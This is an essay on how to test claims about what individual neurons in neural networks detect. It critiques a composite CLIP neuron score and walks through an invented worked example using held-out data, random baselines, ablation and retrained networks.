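Bocini tested ten neurons from a version of CLIP. Two of them, labelled "Trump" and "Sailboat", received the same overall score.

| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |

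The "Trump" neuron has about twice the causal impact of the sailboat neuron, but people recognise sailboats more reliably. A neuron with no causal impact would also score 0.53 if its robustness were 0.30 and its human consistency 0.83. Selectivity was between 0.999 and 1.000 for all ten neurons, so it added about 0.25 to every score and did not help distinguish them.

The average also obscures what its parts measure. Causal impact measures the size of the change, even if the change has nothing to do with sailboats. Bocini measured human consistency using synthesised images, plus photographs that already fitted the label, so that score partly measures how easy a concept is to recognise. We can learn little from it about photographs that activate the neuron but don't fit the label.

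As evidence for the approach, Bocini reports that the average of the other three measurements correlated at 0.33 with human consistency. With ten neurons, a correlation that large could easily be chance (*p* = .35). Bocini does recommend publishing the four measurements beside the average, which would also help readers catch errors, such as a caption that describes the "Arabic Alphabet" neuron as having "zero causality" when its score of 0.207 is the fourth highest of the ten.

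None of the four proposals treats a convincing set of top examples as sufficient evidence. They differ on interventions, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng leave out because they study what activates a neuron. That is reasonable as long as the claim is also only about what activates the neuron.

### One neuron from start to finish

An invented example shows how the tests fit together. A researcher studies a layer of a small language model using 15 million tokens of British news. She divides the articles at random into three parts of 5 million tokens each. She uses one part to find labels and another to test them, and keeps the third in reserve.

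A researcher decides how to choose a neuron before looking at any. She will read the top 20 examples for each of 200 randomly drawn neurons, keep the neurons whose 20 examples all fit a simple label, and pick one of those at random. Fourteen neurons qualify, and the top 20 examples for the one she picks are all names of months.

Her label for the neuron is "names of months". She writes down her predictions that recall and precision will both be at least 80%, that ablating the neuron will make the model worse at predicting a year after a month, and that at least three of four retrained networks will have a matching neuron.

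**Sampling every range.** In the first part of the data, the neuron is active on 6,000 tokens. She reads 50 from each range.

| Activation | Tokens | Months among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 500 | 50 |
| 4 to 6 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 2 to 4 | 1,500 | 42 |
| 0 to 2 | 3,000 | 10 |

When the ranges are weighted by size, about 91% of the activations above 2 are on months, compared with 20% of those below. She limits her claim to activations above 2. If the average activations in the four ranges are 7, 5, 3 and 0.8, those above 2 still make up 84% of the neuron's total activation.

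A short program marks every month in the held-out second part of the text and finds 8,000. The neuron's activation is above 2 on 3,000 tokens, and 2,700 of those are months. As a predictor of activations above 2, the label has 90% recall (2,700 of 3,000) but only 34% precision (2,700 of 8,000), so one of her predictions failed.

She goes back to the first part of the data and reads 100 mentions of months that did not activate the neuron. Nearly all are in phrases such as "in March" or "last March", whereas the top examples contain phrases such as "14 March" or "2 June". She hadn't noticed the numbers when she read those examples. Her new label is "a month that follows a day number". Because she revised the label after seeing the result of one test, she needs fresh data for the next, and she kept some in reserve for this purpose.

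She also tests the new label on a second corpus, 5 million tokens of American news, where most dates are written like "March 14".

| Test data | Label | Active tokens | Tokens that fit | Both | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British news, second part | Names of months | 3,000 | 8,000 | 2,700 | 90% | 34% |
| British news, reserve | A month that follows a day number | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,600 | 87% | 90% |
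| American news | A month that follows a day number | 190 | 150 | 130 | 68% | 87% |

Recall is lower on American news because 40 of the 60 activations that don't fit the label are on "July" in "Fourth of July". She could easily widen the label to include these, but she has no more American text to test the change on, so she reports the misfits instead. The original label would have done far worse on American news, with a precision of 2%, because only 170 of the 7,500 mentions of months activate the neuron.

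**Comparing with random directions.** She runs the same procedure on 400 random directions, setting thresholds so that each direction is active on 3,000 tokens. For 24 of them (6%), all 20 top examples fit a simple label. The same was true of 14 out of 200 neurons (7%), so top examples alone give almost no reason to prefer neurons to random directions. She then labels the 24 directions, revises each label once and scores it on the reserve. The highest F1 is 0.31, compared with 0.88 for the neuron. If the neuron were just another direction, it would have the highest F1 of the 25 only 4% of the time.

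She ablates the neuron by setting it to zero, its usual value. A year follows 1,100 of the 2,900 dates in the reserve, and for those dates the ablation lowers the average probability the model gives to the correct year from 30% to 22%. She also considers whether the neuron merely signals the end of a date. If it did, the ablation should also make the model worse at predicting the commas and full stops that follow the other 1,800 dates, but the probability of the correct token there rises slightly, from 41% to 42%. For comparison, she ablates 20 other neurons that are active on the same dates, one at a time, and none of these ablations lowers the probability of the correct year by more than 2 points.

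In four networks retrained from different starting values, the neurons that best match hers correlate with it at 0.81, 0.76, 0.34 and 0.29. The new label fits the first two neurons well, but no neuron in the other two networks has an F1 above 0.41 for that label. She had predicted a match in at least three networks, so this prediction fails too.

Her published claim could read:

> In British news, 87% of this neuron's activations above 2 are on months that follow a day number (recall), and 90% of such months activate it above 2 (precision). In American news, recall is 68%, because the neuron also responds to "Fourth of July". Ablating the neuron lowers the probability that the network assigns to the correct year after the month from 30% to 22%. We also tested a broader label, "names of months", which failed. Out of 200 neurons, 14 had top examples that all fitted one label, and we chose this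 neuron at random from those 14. When we retrained the network four times, two of the new networks had a similar neuron.

This is less memorable than "the month neuron", but it shows readers where the description should hold and where it probably won't.

### How much evidence each claim needs

Few claims need all of these tests. The table lists the minimum evidence each kind of claim needs and roughly how much time a researcher with working code would take to gather it.

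| Claim | Least evidence | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The top examples share a property | The number that fit, the dataset, and how the researcher chose the neuron | 8 |
| Strong activations are mostly on X | A random sample from each activation range, with a stated threshold | 2 |
| The neuron detects X in this kind of data | Recall and precision, or a correlation, on held-out data | 3 |
| The neuron detects X more generally | The same scores on a different kind of data | 2 |
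| The neuron is clearer than an arbitrary direction | Random directions that have gone through the same selection and scoring | 25 |
| The network uses the neuron for Y | An intervention with effects predicted in advance, and comparison neurons | 8 |
| Other networks have this neuron too | A search of networks trained from different starting values | 8 |

The total is 56 hours. Reading lists of top examples takes about 20 of those hours, at two minutes a list, with about 7 hours for 200 neurons and 13 for 400 random directions. Labelling and scoring the 24 directions takes another 12 hours, at half an hour each. She can reuse both sets of lists and the scores for the 24 directions, so a second neuron in the same layer would take about 24 hours.

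Two assumptions keep the estimate low. The first is that a program can recognise what the neuron is claimed to detect, which is true of a date but not reliably true of something like sarcasm. If three people each spent 30 seconds on each of 400 passages instead, every test would need another 10 hours of their time. The second is that retrained networks are already public, as they are for GPT-2 medium. Training a network of that size, with about 350 million weights, on 300 billion tokens takes roughly 6 × 350 million × 300 billion, or 6 × 10²⁰, operations. That would take 18 days per network on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

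### Room for exploration

Researchers should be able to mention an interesting neuron without first testing it for a week and a half. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers disagree about how to evaluate interpretability work, with some wanting benchmarks and others wanting user studies. It suggests a third model, natural science, in which researchers investigate a network much as biologists investigate an organism. A biologist can publish a careful drawing of a new structure before anyone knows what it does.

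A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, makes a similar comparison with chemistry. The discovery of spectral lines was qualitative, and became quantitative only when Bohr saw how the lines related to electrons. On this view, researchers trained in mature fields may bring the wrong habits to interpretability, where people still debate whether "features" are the right concept.

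The curve study supports open-ended exploration. In the synthesised images, Cammarata and colleagues noticed that the neurons also respond more when there are short lines at right angles to the curve. This didn't follow from any of their four claims, and they still have several competing explanations for it. Strict requirements could also lead researchers to study mostly neurons that are easy to score, such as those for Arabic script, and few that are harder to score, such as those for fantasy games.

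Cammarata and colleagues say that they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and later tests mostly supported this. But the researchers who first saw song titles in a BERT neuron's top examples had as much reason to be confident, and their impression was misleading. Researchers therefore can't tell from a first impression alone whether later tests will support it.

The natural-science model is therefore a good reason to publish early observations, but not to present them as established, because biologists also test their claims about what a structure does. Leavitt and Morcos accept exploration on the same terms, since they treat intuition as the necessary starting point for a hypothesis. A researcher who has read only the top examples can qualify the claim in one sentence: "We looked at 200 neurons, and this one caught our attention." Other people tend to drop such caveats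 when they repeat a finding, so it helps to put the limit in the label itself, with "top examples: months" instead of "month detector".

Even the shorter 24-hour version is impractical for a catalogue of labels, because applying it to all 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium would take one person about 1,200 working years. But the catalogue's publisher could draw 30 labels at random and test each on held-out data and a second corpus, which would take about 150 hours. If 12 of the 30 passed, the share of labels in the whole catalogue that would pass is probably between 23% and 59%. That range is wide, but a user would learn far more about an untested label from it than from ten well-chosen examples.
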